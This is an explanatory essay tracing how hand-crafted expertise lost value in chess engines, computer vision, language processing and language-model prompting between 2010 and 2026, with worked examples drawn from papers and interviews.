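Some of what AlphaGo's builders learned about their own method was out of date in less than two years. In 2016 they reported, based on careful tests, that AlphaGo played best when it gave equal weight to the value network and the random games. In 2017 they dropped the random games entirely.

Most of the displaced game knowledge was still true. AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself, and AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences before coming to prefer some that were new to professionals. A grandmaster's advice about king safety could still help a person, but by 2023 writing it into Stockfish's evaluation added almost nothing to the program's playing strength.

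The builders' other skills kept much more of their value. Stockfish's developers needed fast code to run the network at all. They could trust the 93-point result because they already had Fishtest, which tests each proposed change by playing tens of thousands of games on volunteers' computers. They still use Fishtest and are still improving the search. Such skills may keep their value better in chess than elsewhere, because the rules never change and every game has an undisputed result, advantages that XCON's maintainers lacked.

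## Computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones

By 2010, researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, already used learning algorithms to identify what a picture showed. But they still designed the features by hand, and much of their skill lay in choosing and tuning them.

### What a vision researcher knew in 2010

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and nearly all of them change if a cloud passes or the camera moves. Researchers therefore looked for measurements that stay much the same under such changes. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, credit much of the previous decade's progress to two such measurements, SIFT and HOG.

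SIFT, the "scale-invariant feature transform", finds distinctive points in an image. As Lowe (2004) explains in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, it blurs the image by different amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next and looks for points that stand out. It discards unstable points and finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each of the rest. It then describes the surrounding patch relative to that direction and scale, so rotating or enlarging the image changes the description little. A 500 by 500 pixel image typically yields about 2,000 points. Lowe chose settings, such as the number of blurred copies, by altering 32 test images and counting how often the program found the same points again.

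HOG, the "histogram of oriented gradients", covers the whole image with a grid and records which way the brightness changes in each cell. This invented patch shows the lower left corner of a bright window in a dark wall:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

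For each of the four middle pixels, the program subtracts the brightness on the left from that on the right, and the brightness below from that above. Three of the pixels have a horizontal difference of 40 and no vertical difference, so each adds 40 to the count for 0°. The pixel in row 3, column 3 has a difference of 40 both ways. Its gradient points up and to the right, at 45°, with a strength of √(40² + 40²) = 56.6. The histogram for 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° is therefore:

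(120, 56.6, 0, 0)

Dividing the vector (120, 56.6, 0, 0) by its length, √(120² + 56.6²) = 132.7, gives (0.90, 0.43, 0, 0). Doubling the light doubles every brightness difference and the length, so the result stays the same. The usual version of HOG uses 8-by-8-pixel cells and nine directions, and it rescales each cell together with its neighbours.

Deformable part models used HOG to find objects. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) describes a coarse template for the whole object and eight finer ones for its parts. Imaginary springs connect the parts to the whole. Suppose the template for a head scores 0.3 in the expected place and 0.9 two squares higher, and the spring subtracts 0.1 times the square of the distance. The higher place then scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 2² = 0.5, so the program puts the head there. People drew boxes around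 whole objects in the training pictures, and the algorithm worked out the parts itself.

The Fisher vector was the leading method for labelling whole images. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) fitted a mixture of bell curves to patches from many photographs. The program recorded how the patches in a new image differed from each curve in average and spread. A linear classifier multiplied each of these numbers by a learned weight and added up the results.

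Good results took the kind of skill Domingos called a black art. In 2010, Perronnin and colleagues raised average precision on a standard test from 47.9% to 58.3%, largely by rescaling the vectors, as reported in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*. Sánchez and colleagues used 256 curves, which produced about 64,000 numbers per image and took up 310 gigabytes for 1.2 million images, so they also had to work out how to compress the vectors without losing much accuracy.

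### What a convolutional network learns

The left-to-right subtraction in HOG is a small filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, applied at every position in the image. A convolutional network consists largely of such filters, but their weights start out random and training sets them. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's results, and a final layer classifies the object.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that made this approach dominant. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. The network applies the same filters at 55 × 55 positions. Separate filters for each position would have needed about 105 million weights in that layer alone.

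The network that displaced hand-designed features was itself partly hand-designed, because sharing the filters builds in an assumption that a pattern useful in one part of an image is useful elsewhere too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) defend this choice in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. They argue that even more than a million labelled images cannot fully specify the task, so the model needs "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for missing data.

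After training, the first layer's filters respond to edges at various angles and to contrasts of colour, much as HOG does. To see what higher layers had learned, Girshick and colleagues ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly each region activated individual units in a very similar network. Some units responded to human faces, text or red blobs, and one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, a combination an engineer would be unlikely to design.

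The old and new methods had more in common than their supporters tended to admit. *Deep Fisher Kernels* mentions heated conference debates between the two camps, then describes the Fisher-vector method as a series of linear and non-linear steps, like the layers of a network. The methods differed mainly in training. An engineer settled SIFT's design before seeing the categories, whereas a network adjusts all its layers together to reduce errors in the final answer.

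### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories with the help of online workers paid small sums. An annual challenge began in 2010 with 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each image had one official label, though it might show several objects, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Programs could therefore make five guesses per image, and the top-five error was the share of test images for which all five were wrong.

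The error rates are for the best entries that used only the official training images. The last column shows how Russakovsky and colleagues described the competing teams; their description ends in 2014.

| Year | Winner | Top-five error | Teams using large neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | None of 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | None of 4 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1 of 6 |
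| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | "Vast majority" of 24 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | "Almost all" of 36 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | – |

When trained on the same data in 2012, AlexNet had an error rate 9.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up from the University of Tokyo, a gap about twenty times the margin of error. The figures usually cited, 15.3% against 26.2%, overstate the gap because the 15.3% is for a version of AlexNet that had extra training images. The next three teams after AlexNet all used Fisher vectors, and they finished within a percentage point of one another and no better than the 2011 winner. Their method seems to have reached a plateau, at least with the data and computers of the time.

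Sánchez and colleagues, who worked on Fisher vectors, accepted that AlexNet's results were significantly better. On the 2010 images, the best Fisher-vector system got 25.5% wrong and AlexNet got 17.0% wrong. They pointed out that the Toronto group, unlike their own, had enlarged its training set with shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images. That may explain part of the gap.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained their network in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. They predicted that faster cards and bigger datasets would improve the results without any new ideas. Error kept falling, but new designs contributed a good deal. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers by having each group of layers learn only a correction to add to its input. If no correction helps, the layers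 can learn to output zero, so the input passes through unchanged.

A trained person got about 5.1% of the ImageNet images wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) names ResNet, built by He and colleagues, as the first network to do better, but *Deep Image* (2015) lists another Microsoft network with an error of 4.94% in February of that year. Beating people at this task was also less impressive than it sounds, because few people can tell a thousand categories apart without practice. The organizers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

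Within a year of neural networks' decisive result in this contest, most teams were using them. Comparable shifts took about thirteen years in speech recognition and twelve in computational linguistics. Vision researchers already agreed on the test, and the Toronto group published its code, so rivals could check the result on inexpensive hardware.

But a contest attracts people who want to try the newest method, and 24 teams entered in 2013, up from six the year before, so the field as a whole must have taken longer. The new method also revived an older one, convolutional networks, which had been popular in the 1990s before losing favour. Shortly before AlexNet, a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

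Some experts in hand-designed features switched methods quickly. Oxford's team used Fisher vectors in 2012 and had an error of 27.0%. In 2013 Oxford researchers tried a compromise by stacking Fisher vectors in layers (*Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*). In 2014 two members of the 2012 team came second with a convolutional network that had an error of 7.3%.

### R-CNN and the old detection craft

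At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success would extend to detection, in which a program has to find each object in an image and draw a box around it. The standard test for detection was PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and far fewer labelled images than ImageNet. Its metric, mean average precision, is high when a program finds most of the objects with few false alarms. Progress on the test had been slow since 2010.

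Ross Girshick was well placed to settle the argument because he had helped develop deformable part models. The 2011 release of their code, *Discriminatively Trained Deformable Part Models*, lists him as the contact for questions. In November 2013, he and three colleagues at Berkeley released R-CNN, which combined a neural network with many existing techniques.

An existing program, selective search, proposed about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched each region to a fixed size and passed it through a network like AlexNet, which turned it into 4,096 numbers. A separate linear classifier for each category scored those numbers, and R-CNN dropped regions that overlapped a higher-scoring one.

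Girshick and colleagues compared several systems on the 2010 version of the test:

| System | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam, with selective search | Versions of SIFT | 35.1% |
| R-CNN | Learned | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | Learned | 53.7% |

The comparison between R-CNN and Amsterdam's system is the most informative because both started from the same kind of regions. Learned features account for most of the 15-point difference between them, though the classifiers also differed. On the 2007 version of the benchmark, R-CNN scored 54.2% before box correction, and the part model scored 33.7%.

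PASCAL VOC had too few images to train a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet first and then continued on the detection images, which added 8 points. They took the box correction from part models, along with the practice of retraining a classifier on its own worst false alarms. They also knew which details to check, such as how much a region had to overlap with a real object before the program stopped treating it as background. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so two boxes of 100 pixels that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Setting the threshold at 0.3 instead of the 0.5 used in Amsterdam's system added 5 points.

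The main weakness of part models may have been their hand-designed features. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that each step of a part model could be rewritten as a network layer. With learned features in place of HOG, their version did much better than the original and slightly better than a comparable R-CNN. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) later built movable parts into a deep network that learned them without part labels.

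In 2015 Girshick replaced R-CNN's separate classifiers with an output layer of the network, and later that year he and colleagues at Microsoft trained a network to propose the regions as well. His knowledge of detection had given him a head start, but some of the techniques he carried over into R-CNN were useful for only about two more years.

### Vision transformers

Some of the techniques AlexNet's designers used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition soon became obsolete. They split the network between two graphics cards because one had too little memory, and they worked out which layers should exchange data. They also scaled down a unit's response when its neighbours were very active, which reduced top-five error by 1.2 percentage points. In 2014, a team at Oxford found that this scaling did not help in its deeper network.

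A larger change came from language processing. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets every element of a sequence draw information directly from every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, and the network treats each patch as it would a word. It has to learn from the data which patches matter to each other, whereas a convolutional network is built to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels first.

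Researchers call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) recounts that vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size. After training on 14 million or 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the best results. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

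Krizhevsky and colleagues had already written that convolution made a network easier to train, though its best possible performance was "likely to be only slightly worse". They were right about the trade-off, and convolution's advantage shrank as more training data became available.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the transformer itself. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a regularly updated textbook, puts vision transformers ahead in large-scale image classification, but adds that much of their progress can be carried back into convolutional networks, though this takes more computing power, and that newer chips suit transformers better. In 2023, however, researchers at Google DeepMind gave convolutional networks a similar amount of training to vision transformers on a very large dataset and got similar accuracy. The shift may owe as much to shared tools and hardware as to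 any weakness in convolution. Either way, someone who had spent years designing convolutional layers lost out because interest and money moved elsewhere.

By 2025 the transformer was the usual choice for large vision models. Meta's DINOv3, released that August, is a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks, an older design that was still useful for devices with little computing power.

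Much of what people learned while building convolutional networks applied to transformers too. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, as ResNet does, and people still train them on altered copies of images. Alexander Kolesnikov, one of Dosovitskiy's co-authors, had led work on a ResNet-based system that the vision transformer narrowly beat.

### Where built-in structure still helps

Inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model, are most useful when data are scarce. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) notes that image-GPT, an OpenAI model with almost no such assumptions about images, had to be extremely large to learn what is already built into convolution. This matters for medical scans, because a hospital may have only a few hundred that a specialist has marked up. In 2024 Fabian Isensee and colleagues retested recent methods for outlining organs and tumours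 in three-dimensional scans. Well-tuned convolutional networks still did best, and many claims that newer designs were better did not hold when the methods were compared fairly.

Geometry has lasted longer still. Bundle adjustment, a technique from the 1950s, adjusts the estimated positions of cameras and points to minimise the total difference between where the points should appear in many photographs and where they do appear. For example, if a camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away and 2 metres to the right appears 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 pixels from the centre of the image. A program that wrongly places the point 9 metres away will predict 222 pixels, a difference of 22 pixels.

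SIFT still has a role in reconstructing scenes from photographs, one of the uses Lowe originally had in mind. COLMAP, a popular free program for this task, has long used SIFT by default to find the same point in different pictures.

Learned methods are taking over here too. VGGT, a transformer from Oxford and Meta that won the best paper award at a leading vision conference in 2025, estimates camera positions and depth directly from a set of photographs, with very little geometry built in. It was more accurate than earlier systems that relied on geometric optimization. But its developers made the camera positions even more accurate by refining its output with bundle adjustment.

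## Language processing after 2013, from neural networks to large language models

Language programs kept their hand-designed features a little longer than vision programs did. In 2012 the standard methods were still the statistical ones that had displaced hand-written grammars in the 1990s, and many senior experts had built their careers on them. Over the next ten years, most of what these experts knew about building systems stopped being useful.

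### The pipeline of 2012

Suppose a news agency in 2012 wanted software to record which companies had bought which others. Its engineers would probably have built a pipeline, a series of programs that each worked on the output of the one before. One input might have been the sentence "Acme, a toy maker, bought Bolt in May".

A tagger labelled each word with its part of speech, such as "past-tense verb" for "bought". Its builders had to choose clues, such as endings and capital letters, for labelling words missing from the training data, and retrain it for text unlike the newspapers it had learned from. Good taggers labelled about 97% of the words in newspaper text correctly. But if errors were independent, only 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of 20-word sentences would have no errors.

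A parser then identified "Acme" as the subject of "bought" and "Bolt" as its object. People who built parsers had to know grammatical theory and how collections such as the Penn Treebank marked sentence structure. They also needed skill in search, because a long sentence can have thousands of possible structures.

Engineers next wrote feature templates, which were patterns such as "the previous word plus this word's part of speech" that a program filled in from the training text. With 10,000 words and the Penn Treebank's 45 tags, that one template can produce 450,000 features, so the skill lay in knowing which combinations were useful. To find company purchases in text, an experienced engineer would include the grammatical path from one company's name to the other through "bought", because that path stays the same however many descriptive words come between the names.

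Finally, a classifier added up the weights it had learned for these features. If the path counts for 2.1, the fact that both names are companies counts for 0.8 and the starting value is −1.0, the total is 1.9. A standard formula turns that into the probability of a purchase:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.9)) = 0.87

When the answer was wrong, any of the stages could be at fault, and much of an experienced builder's value came from knowing which stage to check.

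### Word vectors and neural translation

Feature templates treat "Tuesday" as no more similar to "Friday" than to "lawyer" unless somebody supplies a list of weekdays. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that a word's vector helps predict the words around it. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

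If each word had only two numbers, "Tuesday" might be (0.9, 0.1), "Friday" (0.8, 0.2) and "lawyer" (0.1, 0.9). The usual measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. It gives 0.99 for "Tuesday" and "Friday" but 0.22 for "Tuesday" and "lawyer". A classifier that has learned something about Fridays can therefore apply most of it to Tuesdays. Builders could drop many of their word lists and hand-made word classes, though they kept the rest of the pipeline.

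Sequence-to-sequence networks, which several groups developed in 2014, replaced whole translation systems. One part of the network turns a sentence into vectors, and another part uses them to write a new sentence one word at a time. With an addition called attention, the network gives every input word a weight before it writes each output word. Before writing "law", for example, it might give most of the weight to "loi". IBM's translation models had needed a separate procedure to find such matches.

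The leading translation systems of 2012 descended from IBM's. They used tables of millions of matching phrases, a model of how phrases change order, a language model and a set of weights that engineers tuned to balance the parts. A neural system learned to do all of this in one network.

In September 2016 Google began to switch its public translation service to such a network, starting with Chinese to English. People fluent in both languages scored translations of sample sentences from 0 to 6. The old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the change closed 60% of the gap:

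(4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60

Google said it had cut errors by about 60%, although its raters had scored sentences rather than counted mistakes. They also judged each sentence in isolation, which hides errors that depend on the surrounding text. But the comparison was direct, and Google trusted it enough to replace a working product.

Knowledge of the older, phrase-based method stayed useful where translated text was scarce. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on 400,000 words of English and Spanish. The phrase-based system scored 16.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and the neural system scored 1.6. The neural system pulled ahead only with about 24 million words of training text.

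### BERT and the end of separate stages

Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". BERT, which Google released in October 2018, gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. It is a transformer, a network design that vision researchers later adopted. Its developers hid about 15% of the words in a large body of text and trained the network to guess them from the words on both sides.

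Anyone could download the trained BERT model, add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of their own task, a step called fine-tuning. The news agency could mark the two company names in each sentence and train BERT to answer yes or no, without a tagger, a parser or feature templates. Fine-tuned models also replaced many neural networks that researchers had designed for particular tasks only a few years earlier.

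Few specialists had expected this. For an oral history of the period, Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a Google workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed how little its design owed to any insight about language. She said the listeners mainly concluded that it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled his team deciding in 2017 that transformers would be a passing fad. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of language, but he hadn't realized how well a wrong model could do with enough data.

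Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had a better view of the field's progress than most because he checked the results that groups submitted to a public ranking. He noticed that more and more of the gains came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale. He recalled that most people assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. These are memories from several years later, but the admissions are fairly credible because people tend to remember their misjudgements less readily than their successes.

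The old pipeline became a way to describe what BERT does. Some researchers proposed that BERT's layers handle parts of speech, then grammar, then meaning, in roughly the order of the old stages. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024) cites evidence for and against this idea. Testing it requires someone who knows what a parser is supposed to find.

### Exploiting, exploring and starting out

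Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues saw a cycle in such changes. After an important paper, people "exploit" the new method by applying it to one task after another. One interviewee said that fine-tuning BERT for a new task would probably give high accuracy, and the work would end there. Once the easy results run out, more researchers "explore" by looking for the method's faults, making it more efficient or trying something different, until a new method starts the cycle again. Most interviewees considered exploiting low-status work, although one joked that it had produced their own most cited papers.

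Citations show how heavily researchers concentrated on one method. BERT's citation rate was 46.7% in 2021. The only other works that had passed 20% in one year were the paper that introduced the transformer (27% in 2021) and the paper on GloVe, a set of word vectors (21% in 2019). GloVe reached that level the year after BERT's release, so citations lag what builders are adopting.

Interviewees also reported that shared software had cut the time new students needed to get started from about six months to a few weeks. Researchers used to write their own code for each project, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. By the early 2020s, most could download a model and run it with standard tools. Someone who had spent years learning a laboratory's own code therefore lost much of their advantage over newcomers.

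Understanding the code still mattered, because shared tools can hide mistakes. One interviewee described widely used evaluation code that had greatly inflated published scores because it made an unstated assumption about its input. Another found, an hour before a deadline, that students had split the text into words in two different ways within one system, but they published anyway. A third had given up asking students to build methods from scratch because the methods had become too complicated.

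The start-up times are recollections rather than measurements. They also come only from people who had stayed in the field, so they exclude anyone who left because their skills had lost so much value.

### What researchers expected in 2022

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. A user could describe a task in a few lines of English, perhaps with some examples, and the model would often do it with no further training. For many tasks this removed the need for fine-tuning and the labelled data it required, though writing the instructions became a skill of its own.

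Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that it looked as if he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the model logic questions to show his group that it was a party trick, but had to admit that it was more than that.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) from May and June 2022. Only 17% of respondents agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the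 survey.

Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on specific findings from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, since the most cited systems of 2022 did not seem to do so.

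The survey results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had recently published enough to qualify. Americans made up 58% of the 327 but only 35% of the ACL's members, and many of the 327 had heard of the survey through Twitter.

Since then, general language models have become the usual tools for translating, summarizing and answering questions. Opitz and colleagues know of none with built-in assumptions about grammar, and they found no such assumptions in the published training procedure for Meta's Llama 3.1. That counts strongly against the half who expected to need explicit structure, at least for languages with plenty of text. But the survey question was about "some" important problems, so they could still be right if a few hard cases need it.

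The answers on scaling are harder to judge. A person could expect a great deal from larger models and still reject the claim that scaling could solve practically any important problem. Later models also improved through newer kinds of training, such as rewarding a model when its program runs or its proof is correct, so they were not simply larger versions of the models of 2022.

### After ChatGPT

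OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about five months after the survey closed. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers had been working on disappeared in a day. At EMNLP, a leading conference held a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last EMNLP. McCoy compared the effect to being "scooped" by a rival who publishes first, except that ChatGPT ended whole types of research instead of the usual single project.

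Doctoral students had the most to lose, because they had put years into one topic and had no permanent job. Some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, recalled that many who had begun their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Nobody he knew left, though some became cynical or stopped trying very hard. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, learned within days that she would have to choose between training models from scratch and turning existing ones into assistants. She published one of the first open recipes for reproducing ChatGPT, and later founded a company.

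Most of these people had lost their research topic, though what they knew about it was still true. Potts had worked on sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling. He knows as much about it as he ever did, but the question has become peripheral. Not everyone accepted that the old problems were gone. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said she wasn't worried, because she didn't think anyone had solved language.

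Paper counts suggest that the change started well before ChatGPT. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what each EMNLP abstract claimed to contribute, so that a passing mention of a topic would not count. In samples of 748 papers per year, the share that contributed something on parsing fell from 5.1% (about 38 papers) in 2020 to 0.1% (one paper) in 2025. It had already fallen to 1.6% in 2022, in papers written before ChatGPT came out, so BERT and its successors are a likelier cause of that first, larger part of the fall. Karimov and colleagues warn that the decline doesn't mean parsing is solved or worthless, and some of the remaining work is scattered among other topics.

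Newer expertise went out of date too. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, counted the names of models in conference papers. Recurrent networks, the kind Google adopted for translation in 2016, fell from 20% of mentions at EMNLP in 2020 to 2% in 2023. BERT and models derived from it fell from 55% to 25%, but these models still accounted for over 40% of mentions in 2023 in the quarter of language-model papers that used the term "language model" least, where the model was more likely to be just a tool. Knowing how to fine-tune BERT stayed useful longer for people applying language models than for those studying them.

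Most established researchers kept publishing on language processing. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) identified 5,403 authors who had concentrated on the subject between 2015 and 2020, of whom 4,181 (77%) published on it again between 2021 and 2026. A single paper in 2021 was enough to qualify, so the figure doesn't measure how many continued after ChatGPT, and some of the other 23% would have left anyway. The share of the remaining researchers' papers that appeared at language-processing venues fell from about 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences grew.

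### What linguists still supply

Opitz and colleagues accept that linguistics is no longer central to building practical systems, and that many systems might look much the same if their builders had known little about how language works. But they argue that linguistic knowledge still matters for preparing data, testing systems, handling languages with little text and explaining what models do.

Once translation systems became fluent, untrained raters could no longer rank them reliably. A 2021 study found that only professional translators put them in the right order. Another study from that year found that most automatic scoring methods barely penalized a translation that reversed a negation, so a developer relying on those scores could have made a system worse without noticing.

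In *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, Nissim (2026) found similar problems in Italian. Many "Italian" models were built from Meta's Llama models, and Italian made up about 0.11% of the training data for Llama 2. Their builders then trained them on machine-translated instructions and tested them on machine-translated questions. One English test question asks what your hallux is (the big toe). Italian uses "alluce" for both terms, so the translated question contains its own answer. The models she discusses date from 2020 to 2024, but better models would not repair a faulty question. She wants tests originally written in Italian by native speakers, and complains that the field has lost interest in language itself.

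The evidence on languages with little text is mixed. In one experiment, researchers gave language models a linguist's grammar book for a language with very little other written material. The models could translate somewhat, but did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, though they would still need someone to write the book. However, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) reports that papers on part-of-speech tagging for African languages fell from 25 in 2020 to 8 in 2024, while papers on generating text rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024. The paper suggests that language models are taking over the traditional tasks in these languages too. These counts reflect researchers' interests and don't show that the models work well in those languages.

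Linguists' concepts are also useful for studying language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that researchers who look inside the models need those theories to explain the linguistic behaviour they find.

In a July 2026 keynote at the ACL's annual meeting, Philip Resnik warned of a "success catastrophe". According to his summary in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, commercial success has led the field to neglect both earlier knowledge and language as a subject in its own right. This was a long-held view, as he had co-edited a book on combining linguistic and statistical methods thirty years before. He now thinks the field can no longer correct itself as it used to, because the dominant methods need enormous resources and a few companies hold most of the power.

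Church and Liberman noted in 2021 that computational linguistics courses were dropping older topics to make room for current methods. If that continues, too few people may be able to spot a question like the one about the big toe.

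## Prompting and scaffolding skill for language models, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3's users soon found that its results depended heavily on how they worded a task. Over the next few years, writing prompts and building software around language models became a craft with its own textbooks and job titles. Some of the craft's best-known techniques stopped helping the strongest models within about two years.

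### One task in four styles

Suppose a clinic wants a model to answer this question: "We have 3 boxes of 12 masks and use 8 masks a day. For how many full days will they last?" The answer is 4, because 36/8 = 4.5. A builder could add to the bare question in several ways:

| Style | What the builder adds |
|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | A solved example: "A shop has 2 crates of 10 apples and sells 6 a day. For how many full days will they last? Answer: 3" |
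| Chain-of-thought prompt | The same example with its working: "2 × 10 = 20 apples, and 20/6 = 3.3, so they last 3 full days. Answer: 3" |
| Ensemble | Code that asks the question five times and takes the most common answer, so that 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4.5 give 4 |
| Scaffold | Code that lets the model look up the stock list and run calculations, and that returns any answer that isn't a whole number |

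Few-shot examples show the model what kind of answer to give. Chain-of-thought examples also get it to write out intermediate steps. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so it can use earlier steps to work out later ones. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a builder had to write new examples for each kind of problem. Also in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often helped too, though usually less than good examples did.

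Ensembles rely on errors cancelling out. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

A scaffold, which many builders call a harness, is code that runs a model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the code carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then generates its next step. The builder chooses the tools and decides what to drop when the conversation exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

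### How reasoning moved inside the model

A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't change the model itself. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If three out of ten attempts reach the correct answer, training reinforces whatever those three did, such as rounding down at the end.

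*Exstill* (2026) describes how a model trained on enough problems produces long chains of thought in which it tries different strategies and recognizes its own mistakes. *Semantic Deception* (2025) contrasts this with GPT-4o, an ordinary model that writes its reasoning as part of its answer when prompted to. Wei and Kojima were right that writing out steps helps, but o1 and R1 do so without being asked, so builders no longer needed to know how to prompt for them.

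Researchers at Microsoft designed Medprompt in 2023 to help GPT-4 with medical exams. For each question, it found similar solved questions and added them to the prompt with explanations that GPT-4 had written, which worked better than explanations by human experts. It then had GPT-4 answer the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and took a majority vote.

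A year after introducing Medprompt, some of the same researchers compared GPT-4 using that method with a newer model, o1-preview. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports results on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions like those in US medical licensing exams. GPT-4 got 81.4% right with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, while o1-preview got 96.0% given only the questions. o1-preview also beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on seven of eight other benchmarks. One was a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers to it.

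o1-preview was also a newer model, so its lead may not have come entirely from reasoning. Nori and colleagues ran a better test by applying Medprompt's techniques to o1-preview itself. Five solved examples lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and overall, examples did slightly more harm than good across the benchmarks. Ensembles, which need more computation but almost no skill in writing prompts, still helped on every benchmark.

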